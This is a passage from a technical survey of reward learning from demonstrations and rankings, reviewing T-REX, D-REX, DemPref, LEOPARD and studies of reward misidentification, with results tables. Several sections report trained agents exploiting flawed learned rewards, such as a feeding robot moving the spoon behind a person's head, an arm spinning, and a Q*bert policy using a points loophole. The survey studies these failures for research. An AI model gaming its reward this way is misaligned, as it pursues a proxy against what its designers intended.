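| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

State-only AIRL scored close to chance on three bodies and well below it on HalfCheetah. New policies trained on DARL's reward came close to the returns of policies trained on the true reward, while the other adversarial methods failed to produce a working policy. The consistency scores probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because each reward was scored on the policies trained on it, and high consistency is easier to achieve on a policy that improves steadily than on one that wavers.

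The last column of the table shows a test of the forgetting explanation, in which the discriminator kept training on all of the policy's past data. GAIL's consistency rose on three bodies but fell on HalfCheetah. Removing DARL's mutual-information term tests the other explanation. On HalfCheetah, a version without the term could still train a new policy under the original gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed. This experiment therefore supports Fu and colleagues' diagnosis, that shaping ties a reward to the dynamics it was learned under, more than it supports their remedy of a state-only reward.

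DARL's penalty removes some of the information that its codes need. A leg's position, for example, matters to the reward but also predicts where the leg will be next. Luo and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.0003 for two of the bodies, 0.01 for HalfCheetah and 1 for the ant, and found that a weight too low or too high spoiled the reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have trouble choosing the weight. When Luo and colleagues changed the damping of the joints as well as gravity, DARL's reward produced much lower returns on the ant than a copied GAIL policy did. They suspect that the ant's large state and action spaces make the relevant information harder to separate.

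### Objects that no demonstration contained

All of these tests keep the same kinds of measurement, such as joint angles, though the values may be new. A household robot also meets objects that its reward has no input for. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and now finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person needs the clay.

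Data about paintbrushes can't determine how clay should score, no matter how much there is. GIFT, published in March 2026, gets the missing assumption from a language model, GPT-4o. The model first receives descriptions of the demonstrations and of ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as shortest paths, and infers what the person wanted, for example "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, it matches each one to a training object that has the same role in that intention, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then scores a trajectory with clay as if the clay were a paintbrush, without changing the linear reward it learned by maximum-entropy IRL.

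Which objects match depends on the inferred intention. If the person had been setting aside painting supplies, watercolours would match a paintbrush and clay would not. The language model did worse when Amin and colleagues withheld the intention and asked it to match objects by common sense alone, mostly because it classified relevant objects as irrelevant.

GIFT was tested with a simulated arm on four tabletop tasks and more than 50 unseen objects. For each scene, 250 pairs of trajectories were generated to check how often the reward was higher for the one that fitted the true intention. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or with the language model but without the intention. GIFT beat the best of these by about 7% on the two simpler tasks, one of which was keeping liquids away from electronics, and by about 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer.

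Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from matching, but the bound compares the matched trajectory's score with the frozen reward's score for the new trajectory. GIFT is meant to replace that second score because it is unreliable, so the bound does not limit how far GIFT's score can be from what the person wants. The language model can infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and GIFT has no step for detecting this and checking with the person. The experiments also did not include a retraining test. The reward ranked trajectories that the researchers had generated, and on a physical arm it scored random sets of four candidates, so no policy could search for behaviour that the reward overrates.

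## Simulation tests of rewards learned from rankings

In most of the experiments above, the demonstrator was close to optimal, so a new policy could at best match it. Rankings allow a harder test, in which all the ranked trajectories are poor. A policy that does well in this test has outperformed its data by following the learned reward in states outside the ranked trajectories. The best-known experiments of this kind succeeded on most tasks. Later researchers used hundreds of times as many comparisons, and their learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but the policies trained on those rewards often failed.

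### Learning from poor play

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) presented T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX uses trajectories ranked from worst to best and the Bradley-Terry loss to fit a neural network that gives each state a reward. It ignores actions, so it needs only recordings of the states.

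Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore trains on pairs of short clips from the trajectories and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Some labels are wrong, because a good trajectory can contain weak moments, but the method can generate thousands of labelled pairs. For most of the Atari games, the clip from the better trajectory also had to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which favours rewards that rise as a game goes on.

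To produce demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and recorded it at intervals during training. They ranked the recordings by true score but hid the score display from the reward network. They then froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch, so every T-REX result is a retraining test.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
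|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

The two imitation methods try to reproduce the demonstrations, so their low scores on poor data are expected, and methods like GAIL do badly on Atari even with near-optimal data. The comparison with the best demonstration is more informative, and T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. However, each score comes from the best of three training runs, which the researchers could pick only because they knew the true score.

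The other tests used simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The figures are distances, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
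| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, a policy trained on a reward learned from nine very poor trajectories nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On the ant, more and better demonstrations hardly helped, and the T-REX policy travelled a much shorter distance than the best demonstration. Behavioural cloning reached 26.6 using only the best of the 40 demonstrations.

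T-REX can work with an imperfect ranking. On Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Results were also similar on most robot tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by date, assuming that a learning agent's later attempts are better than its earlier ones.

Paid online workers also compared the Atari recordings. Their majority judgements matched the true scores in 59% of pairs for Enduro, 88% for Breakout, and between those figures for the other games. With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The share of correct labels was a poor predictor of the policy's score. In Beam Rider, where only 63% were correct, the policy scored slightly more than with perfect rankings, but in Pong, where 80% were correct, it scored −13, worse than the best demonstration.

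### Better play without a correct reward

The simulated robots trained with T-REX mostly did more of what the demonstrations showed. HalfCheetah learns to crawl before it tries to walk upright. When Brown and colleagues used only its earliest and worst attempts as demonstrations, the new policy also crawled, but faster. Only the best of the three sets of demonstrations led to a near-optimal gait. The learned reward apparently extended the trend that faster is better, but did not lead to a better way of moving.

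Brown and colleagues examined the learned reward directly by plotting predicted returns against true returns for new trajectories, some far better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five of the Atari games and less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Space Invaders, the highest predicted reward went to a screen on which the player had destroyed every alien. No demonstration had got that far, so this is direct evidence that the learned reward scored an unvisited state sensibly.

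A policy can score well even when its learned reward extrapolates badly. T-REX had its largest gain in Q*bert, where it scored about 40 times as high as the best demonstration, although predicted and true returns agreed poorly. The policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge of the board, which no demonstration did. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Training on it happened to raise the score from −6 to −2, so Pong counts as a success in the table even though the policy was rewarded for the wrong goal.

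The plots are also limited because the new trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward. These agents have no reason to visit states that the learned reward overrates, so the learned reward can rank all of their behaviour correctly and still lead a policy that optimises it into those states.

T-REX scored zero in Hero. Trained on recordings of novice human players, it outscored the best of them in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. Brown and colleagues note that the games it failed on involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. In such games, no single trend separates good play from bad.

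### Rankings from added noise

D-REX ranks trajectories from a cloned policy by the amount of added noise, with the noisiest ranked lowest. Brown and colleagues replaced a share ε of the policy's actions with random ones, for values of ε from near 0 to 1, and then ran T-REX on the ranked trajectories. They used 20 noise levels with five trajectories each for the robots, and five levels with 20 trajectories each for the Atari games.

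Ranking trajectories by how much noise was added to a cloned policy works if the policy is clearly better than random behaviour and more noise makes it worse. Both were true on average in the tasks that Brown and colleagues checked. Added noise would make a dish robot drop many dishes, and these trajectories would rank low. The learner would then have evidence that dropping dishes is bad, although the demonstrator never dropped any. The data still contain almost no behaviour better than the demonstrator's, so any improvement on the demonstrator depends on the upward trend in the rankings continuing beyond that level.

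From a single mediocre demonstration, D-REX raised HalfCheetah's return from 188 to 973. With ten demonstrations per game, it raised the best score from 2,216 to 7,220 in Beam Rider and from 59 to 95 in Breakout. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

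Noise worsens many aspects of an agent's behavior, including how long it survives, so D-REX might learn to reward only survival. Brown and colleagues checked this by training agents on a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX outperformed these agents in every game except Pong, so it had learned to reward more than survival. This check does not rule out other false cues that noise also removes, such as smooth movement.

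### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave the learner much better conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy and recorded 324 trajectories, then used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs without error. In the main experiment, the reward network's inputs contained all the information needed to work out the true reward.

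The tests used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
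| Success, trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the successful policy in all three tasks. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to optimise a good reward, the successful policy would have had the higher learned return, so the fault is reward misidentification.

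The 52,326 comparisons were less varied than their number suggests, because they all came from 324 trajectories of a single expert with varying amounts of noise. The test set contained another 60 trajectories from the same source, so it could not reveal errors in states that this source never reached. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

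In Feeding, the reward network learned a signed distance to the mouth instead of an absolute one, so its reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A reward for being close to the mouth is −|x|. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front, where −|x| equals x, so the reward x fits those positions perfectly. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10, but the learned one is +10. The network correctly ranked spilled food below successful feeding, but it ranked moving the spoon behind the head above both.

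HalfCheetah was an exception among Tien and colleagues' tasks. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the bad policy, and the remaining shortfall came largely from reinforcement learning itself. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, so a network that extends the trend in its data predicts the reward correctly. In Feeding, the trend reverses at the mouth, and very little of the data lay beyond that point. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between T-REX's successes and these failures.

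Itch Scratching has a different difficulty. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it gave high weight to the actions of two joints near the end of the arm, and the robot swung the last part of the arm in circles near the itch. More data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had happened.

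### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden facts

Tien and colleagues also varied the inputs and labels. The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the force of the movement, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy trained on this learned reward folded the arm and spun it.

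A small weight can do this because optimisation can push an input far beyond its range in the training data. If the weight on speed is 0.1, a normal reach at speed 2 earns an extra 0.2 per step, which hardly affects any comparison, but a spin at speed 100 earns an extra 10. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy in Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, where the false cue was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input that the true reward also uses.

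Tien and colleagues simulated a teacher who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which made under 3% of the labels wrong. Held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse, and adding more of these comparisons seemed to make them worse still. In theory, these errors carry information about the size of reward differences, but only if the data include every pair. T-REX tolerated many more errors on Hopper, another task that mainly requires moving forward.

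EPIC distances measured in Feeding show the same pattern. On the trajectories used for reward learning, the reward learned from imperfect labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, a larger reward network fit the training data better than a smaller one but fit worse on the states the policy visited.

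In another experiment on Feeding, the reward network received no information about the food. The robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward also received no information about the food, but it succeeded 99% of the time. The true reward penalised every spill, so the policy could learn to keep the spoon steady, whereas the learned reward could not distinguish a full spoon from an empty one.

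When the reward network's input included information about the food in this experiment, the success rate was 97%, compared with 60% in the main experiment. The difference apparently comes from a larger network, since Feeding with the full data set was the only case that kept improving as the network grew. The error about the back of the head was therefore avoidable, but higher validation accuracy did not mean that a network was free of it. Some of Tien and colleagues' rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

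### Rewards that train only one policy

T-REX used fixed sets of comparisons, as did Tien and colleagues' main experiments. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons while the policy was learning, so that each new round covered the policy's latest behaviour. This *online* method can produce a good policy but a reward that is useless for training another policy.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this on HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons. They varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. The more the original policy trained, the better it did, but the worse new policies did in the retraining test.

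The likely reason is that a policy with a lot of practice soon produces mostly good behaviour, so most comparisons are between two good clips. With less practice, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad, so it needs a reward that can distinguish bad behaviour from slightly better behaviour. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in GAIL's discriminators from late in training, which could no longer score clumsy behaviour properly.

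Tien and colleagues found HalfCheetah's reward fairly easy to learn, but their trajectories ranged from random movement to expert running, whereas McKinney and colleagues' longest runs supplied little besides good running. Learning even a simple reward can fail if the data cover only a narrow range of quality. In a small grid world that McKinney and colleagues also tested, however, extra practice did not harm new policies.

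### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Online comparisons should in principle correct errors like the one in Feeding, because someone would rank the behavior low as soon as the robot moved the spoon behind the head. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent learned to play endless volleys when trained on a fixed set of comparisons, which is evidence that updating the comparisons during training matters.

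New comparisons were not enough to produce a good policy in Tien and colleagues' preliminary test. After the usual training, they repeatedly recorded ten trajectories from the newest policy, compared these with each other and with the old trajectories, and updated the reward and then the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. Each update may have corrected the latest false cue, and the policy then came to exploit another, but the experiment did not establish this. Other schedules, with more new data or longer training per round, might work better.

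The two collection methods can therefore miss different states. A fixed set can cover many levels of skill, but its collector has to guess which states the final policy will visit. Online comparisons cover states that the current policy visits, but they may leave out those that the next policy will need. Mixing old and new trajectories addresses both problems in principle, but Tien and colleagues' rounds, which used such a mixture, show that it isn't guaranteed to work.

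An ensemble, which averages several reward networks, is a simple safeguard against falsely high rewards in states with few comparisons. McKinney and colleagues built a grid with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so there were few comparisons from the outer room, and a single network sometimes gave high rewards to arbitrary squares there. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

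Averaging helps because the networks make different random errors. If five networks have independent errors of the same typical size in some square, the error of their average is about √5, or 2.2, times smaller, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the true rewards. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share, and five networks trained on spoons approaching from the front would probably all continue the same trend behind the head. T-REX used ensembles of five networks for its robots, and the ant still failed.

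Tien and colleagues also tried penalising unfamiliar behaviour. They trained a separate network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the comparison data, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the results got worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the penalty as well as in the reward. They froze the separate network before training the policy, so one that keeps learning might be harder to exploit.

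### Choosing more informative rankings

In the Feeding task, adding noise to the expert produced demonstrations of widely varying quality, but few had the spoon behind the head. Comparing a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head would have been far more useful than another thousand comparisons of careful and clumsy approaches from the front. This illustrates the coverage requirement in the proofs for limited data.

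Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for such comparisons in existing data. They built six grid-world tasks with false cues. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. If most trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and a learner may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal, so an agent can earn the reward by standing still anywhere. In the other tasks, the false cue is the goal's usual position or colour, which is right about 90% of the time in training.

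The IMPEC method keeps a sorted list of trajectories. It picks the unranked trajectory whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward network's weights, then uses comparisons to find that place. In a list of 100 trajectories this takes about seven comparisons, because each one halves the remaining range. The new position then implies a comparison with every other trajectory in the list.

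On the lava task, where the agent must cross a row of lava to reach the goal, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard comparisons. The spread over five runs was 2.0 for IMPEC and 12.8 for the standard method, because only some of the standard runs learned the false cue. For the same reason, picking the best of three runs, as in the Atari results for T-REX and D-REX, can hide a serious problem. IMPEC did clearly better on four of the six tasks, but with five runs each, the statistical evidence is weak. Every method failed on a task that involved finding the right door.

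IMPEC can only choose among recorded trajectories, so it helps if a few of them contradict the false cue, for example if the agent stops in the wrong place and the water is calm. If none do, every ranking of the data is compatible with the cue. Chen and colleagues also kept errors in the answers fairly rare. One wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place in the list, which makes many of the implied comparisons wrong.

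Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the reward is before relying on a policy. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, draw many possible rewards, with those that explain the rankings better appearing more often. They do this by freezing all but the last layer of a reward network, so that each state has fixed features, and sampling different weights for that layer. A policy's return under any sampled reward is then

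$$J_w(\pi) = w \cdot \Phi_\pi,$$

where w is the vector of sampled weights and Φ_π contains the policy's expected feature totals. Once Φ_π is known, checking a policy against another reward takes a single multiplication of vectors. The researchers generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

If a policy does well under the average reward but very badly under some plausible rewards, it may be exploiting an error. Brown and Niekum suggest that lower bounds on return could help detect this. However, all the sampled rewards share the same frozen features. If only the signed distance distinguishes a spoon at the mouth from one behind the head, the samples will differ in how steeply the reward rises but not in where it starts to fall.

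### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even if its reward contains no error. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Chen and colleagues describe a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, so the agent may learn to run right instead of to the coin. The reward for collecting the coin is correct throughout. The policy's mistake shows only when the coin is somewhere else.

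Goal misgeneralisation can produce the same behaviour as reward misidentification, but the remedy differs. The CoinRun agent's reward is correct, so the agent will learn to collect the coin if it trains further in levels with the coin in new places. Further training on the learned reward will make Tien and colleagues' feeding robot better at moving the spoon behind the head. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function can also distinguish the two problems. An agent that runs past the coin receives no reward, whereas the bad feeding policy scores higher than the good one under the learned reward.

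Goals that a policy picks up in this way are surprisingly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with a correct reward to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Each test maze contained two objects. Many of the objects were new to the agent, and the training reward did not determine which one it should choose. Still, a single score per object, fitted with the Bradley-Terry model's logistic rule, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit.

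Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents that had trained on two objects in turn also kept some attraction to features of the first, even when these were no longer connected with the reward. If the objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the second object's other feature became less attractive. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences by modelling each agent as a few weights on colours and shapes and simulating how training would change them. Their mazes are simple, and it is unclear how far such predictions extend to more complex agents.

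These leftover goals complicate tests of learned rewards. If researchers train an existing policy further on a frozen reward and the policy then pursues the wrong object in a new environment, the cause may be the reward or the policy's earlier training. Training a new policy from scratch rules out earlier training as the cause, although the new policy can still misgeneralise from its training environment.

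## Experiments that use both kinds of data, and studies with human teachers

The simulation results for demonstrations and for rankings are hard to compare because the tasks, algorithms and amounts of data differed. A few groups have used both kinds of data on the same task, some with human teachers. Most wanted to combine the two, and few tested each separately under equal conditions.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

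*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations to find roughly the right reward and comparisons to refine it. The premise is that a demonstration is more informative than a comparison but less accurate. DemPref assumes that the return of a trajectory ξ is w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) contains the trajectory's feature totals and the weight vector w has a length of at most 1.

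At the start, all such weight vectors are equally likely. After n demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ, the learner's belief in w is

$$b(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Bigr),$$

where a small β_D means that the learner expects clumsy demonstrations. The program then generates two trajectories and asks the person which is better. It multiplies the belief in each w by the probability of that answer under the Bradley-Terry model, and repeats the process with a new pair.

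DemPref originally chose the pair whose answer would remove the most probability from the belief, whichever way the person answered. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score on this criterion, although the answer to such a question is worthless. They choose the question with the highest information gain instead:

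$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer} \mid b) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\bigr].$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. A question comparing two identical trajectories has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the plausible weights predict one answer with certainty and the other half predict the opposite, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The robot stops when no question has enough gain to justify what it requires, such as the person's time.

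Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in a driving simulator, a moon-landing game and a simulated robot arm, with eight runs each. They measured accuracy by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. With one demonstration, ten questions gave the same accuracy as 30, 35 and 20 questions without a demonstration, respectively. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the driving and landing tasks but worse on the arm. They blame the low quality of the arm demonstrations, although a planning algorithm had generated them from the true reward.

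Another possible cause is that the formula for the belief leaves out the normalising sum Z, which accounts for what else the demonstrator could have done. Without Z, the most probable weights point in the direction of the demonstrated feature totals. Suppose a demonstration scores 2 for closeness to the goal and 6 for distance from an obstacle. The most probable weights are then 0.32 and 0.95. They would be the same even if every possible trajectory scored 6 for distance, in which case the demonstration would carry no information about obstacles. More demonstrations strengthen this bias.

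Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that choosing the best question at each step produces the best series, which isn't always true. In their simulations, with 100 runs on each of four tasks, putting the demonstration first gave a small but consistent advantage.

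### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a physical Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. The robot had to bring its hand close to a goal while keeping it low and away from a block. Each person trained it once by IRL with five demonstrations and once by DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they had given similar accuracy with a simulated teacher.

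For each learned reward, the researchers trained a new policy in simulation and ran it on the real robot in a layout that differed from the training layout. This was a retraining test in a changed environment, judged by the participants' opinions instead of a true reward. The participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the IRL robot and preferred it for future use (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases the IRL robot did not reach for the goal. Several of the IRL rewards put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the two test layouts.

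Such an error can remain hidden during training. Suppose that reaching the goal brings the hand 40 centimetres closer to it and 20 centimetres closer to the block. If each centimetre of distance from the block counts b times as much as a centimetre of progress, the robot reaches out when b is below 2. In a new layout where the same 40 centimetres of progress brings the hand 35 centimetres closer to the block, b must be below about 1.1. A robot that learned a value of 1.5 would therefore reach out in the training layout but not in the new one.

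The study had no group that used only comparisons, so it is unclear whether the DemPref robot did better because of the type of feedback or because the questions showed a wider range of trajectories. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparisons may work better when training lacks variety, but leave this for future work. Bıyık and colleagues report the same 15-person study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

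The participants did not find DemPref easier to use than IRL, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Some of the questions were hard to answer. In further studies, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people about the physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by the original criterion and 15 chosen by information gain. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from them. These studies did not include demonstrations or a changed environment.

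### How human errors distort the reward

Many of Palan and colleagues' participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. If the hand swings wide of the block because the controls are awkward, IRL infers that the person wanted to stay away from the block. This might explain why some of the learned rewards gave too much weight to avoidance, though the researchers did not test it. Modeling the demonstrator as clumsier reduces the influence of each demonstration, but an error repeated in every demonstration still adds up.

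Even skilled demonstrators may not act the way they want a robot to act. Bıyık and colleagues cite driving research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. A reward learned from their own driving would be too aggressive, and more recordings would not correct it.

Comparisons avoid both problems because people judge what the robot does, but the learner will misinterpret their judgements if it assumes summed rewards and people follow Knox and colleagues' model, which is based on regret. For a clip σ from state s₀ to state sₙ, in a deterministic task without discounting, the regret is

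$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \bigl[G(\sigma) + V(s_n)\bigr],$$

where V(s) is the best return available from s and G(σ) is the sum of the rewards in the clip. The probability of preferring a clip is then a logistic function of how much lower its regret is.

Suppose the dish robot, which gets 20 for putting a dish in its slot and −1 for every step, is eight steps from finishing. In one clip it takes two steps towards the rack, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 12 − (−2 + 14) = 0 and the second has a regret of 12 − (−2 + 10) = 4, so the regret model predicts that the person will choose the first about 98% of the time.

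A learner that assumes summed rewards will turn these answers into a shaped reward of 0 for each step towards the rack and −2 for each step away. The 20 for finishing the task disappears, because the last step is no better than any other correct step. This shaping can do harm if the learned reward depends only on the state and action and the environment changes. If a new barrier blocks the direct route, for example, pushing towards the rack still earns 0 even though the robot no longer moves, while each detour step away from the rack earns −2. The robot then gets the most reward by pushing against the barrier forever.

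Accurate answers can also mislead a learner that lacks the right features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the task's features, its performance fell as it received more comparisons. It attributed answers about the missing feature to the two features it had. With Mehta and Losey's own method, which does not need a list of features, demonstrations and comparisons together gave more information than demonstrations alone.

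### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the two kinds of data without assuming known features. They first trained a policy to imitate expert play. A teacher then compared clips of the policy's behaviour, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward network learned from these comparisons. The policy trained on this reward while the teacher made new comparisons, and it continued to learn from the demonstrations.

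The experiments covered nine games, with three runs for each setting and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. The teacher was usually a program with access to the true score, though human contractors also took part. The measure was the game score after 50 million steps.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, according to the paper's main text, although the abstract reports only seven wins. Adding demonstrations to comparisons greatly improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they made results worse in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

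These results do not show whether demonstrations or rankings produce a better reward, because the imitation baseline copied actions without learning a reward. An IRL baseline might also have done poorly, since Brown and colleagues noted in their T-REX work that such methods had a poor record on Atari.

The demonstrations helped largely by changing which clips the teacher saw. An agent that explores at random in Montezuma's Revenge rarely makes progress, so its clips contain little worth comparing. An agent that has first imitated an expert reaches later parts of the game, and the teacher can judge its behaviour there. The final policies could reach states that no demonstration contained, but new comparisons kept correcting the reward there, so the scores don't measure how well a fixed reward extends to unseen states.

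### Treating demonstrations as rankings

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, put both kinds of data into a single ranking loss. Their method, LEOPARD, places good demonstrations above everything the agent does and bad demonstrations below it. For each trajectory τ that ranks above others, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(G_\theta(\tau))}{\exp(G_\theta(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' \text{ below } \tau}\exp(G_\theta(\tau'))}.$$

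For a single comparison, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. For a demonstration, the sum runs over the agent's recorded trajectories and any lower-ranked demonstrations. This sum replaces Z, so the learner no longer needs to account for every trajectory the person could have produced.

The researchers tested different mixtures of feedback from simulated teachers on four tasks. The table gives the average true return over 16 runs.

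| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Good demonstrations did at least as well as comparisons on every task, but this does not mean that they are more informative, because the researchers chose the amount of each to give moderately good results on its own. The mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations used half as much of each, and on every task except Lunar Lander it did about as well as the better of the two, or better. Its lead on HalfCheetah is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The Cliff Walking averages exclude a few runs in which the agent fell off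 the cliff very often, including three of the 16 runs that used only good demonstrations.

All these scores come from policies trained alongside the reward in the original environment. They show which feedback produced good behaviour there, but not whether the reward would work for a new policy or a changed task.

### Better labels or more bad behaviour?

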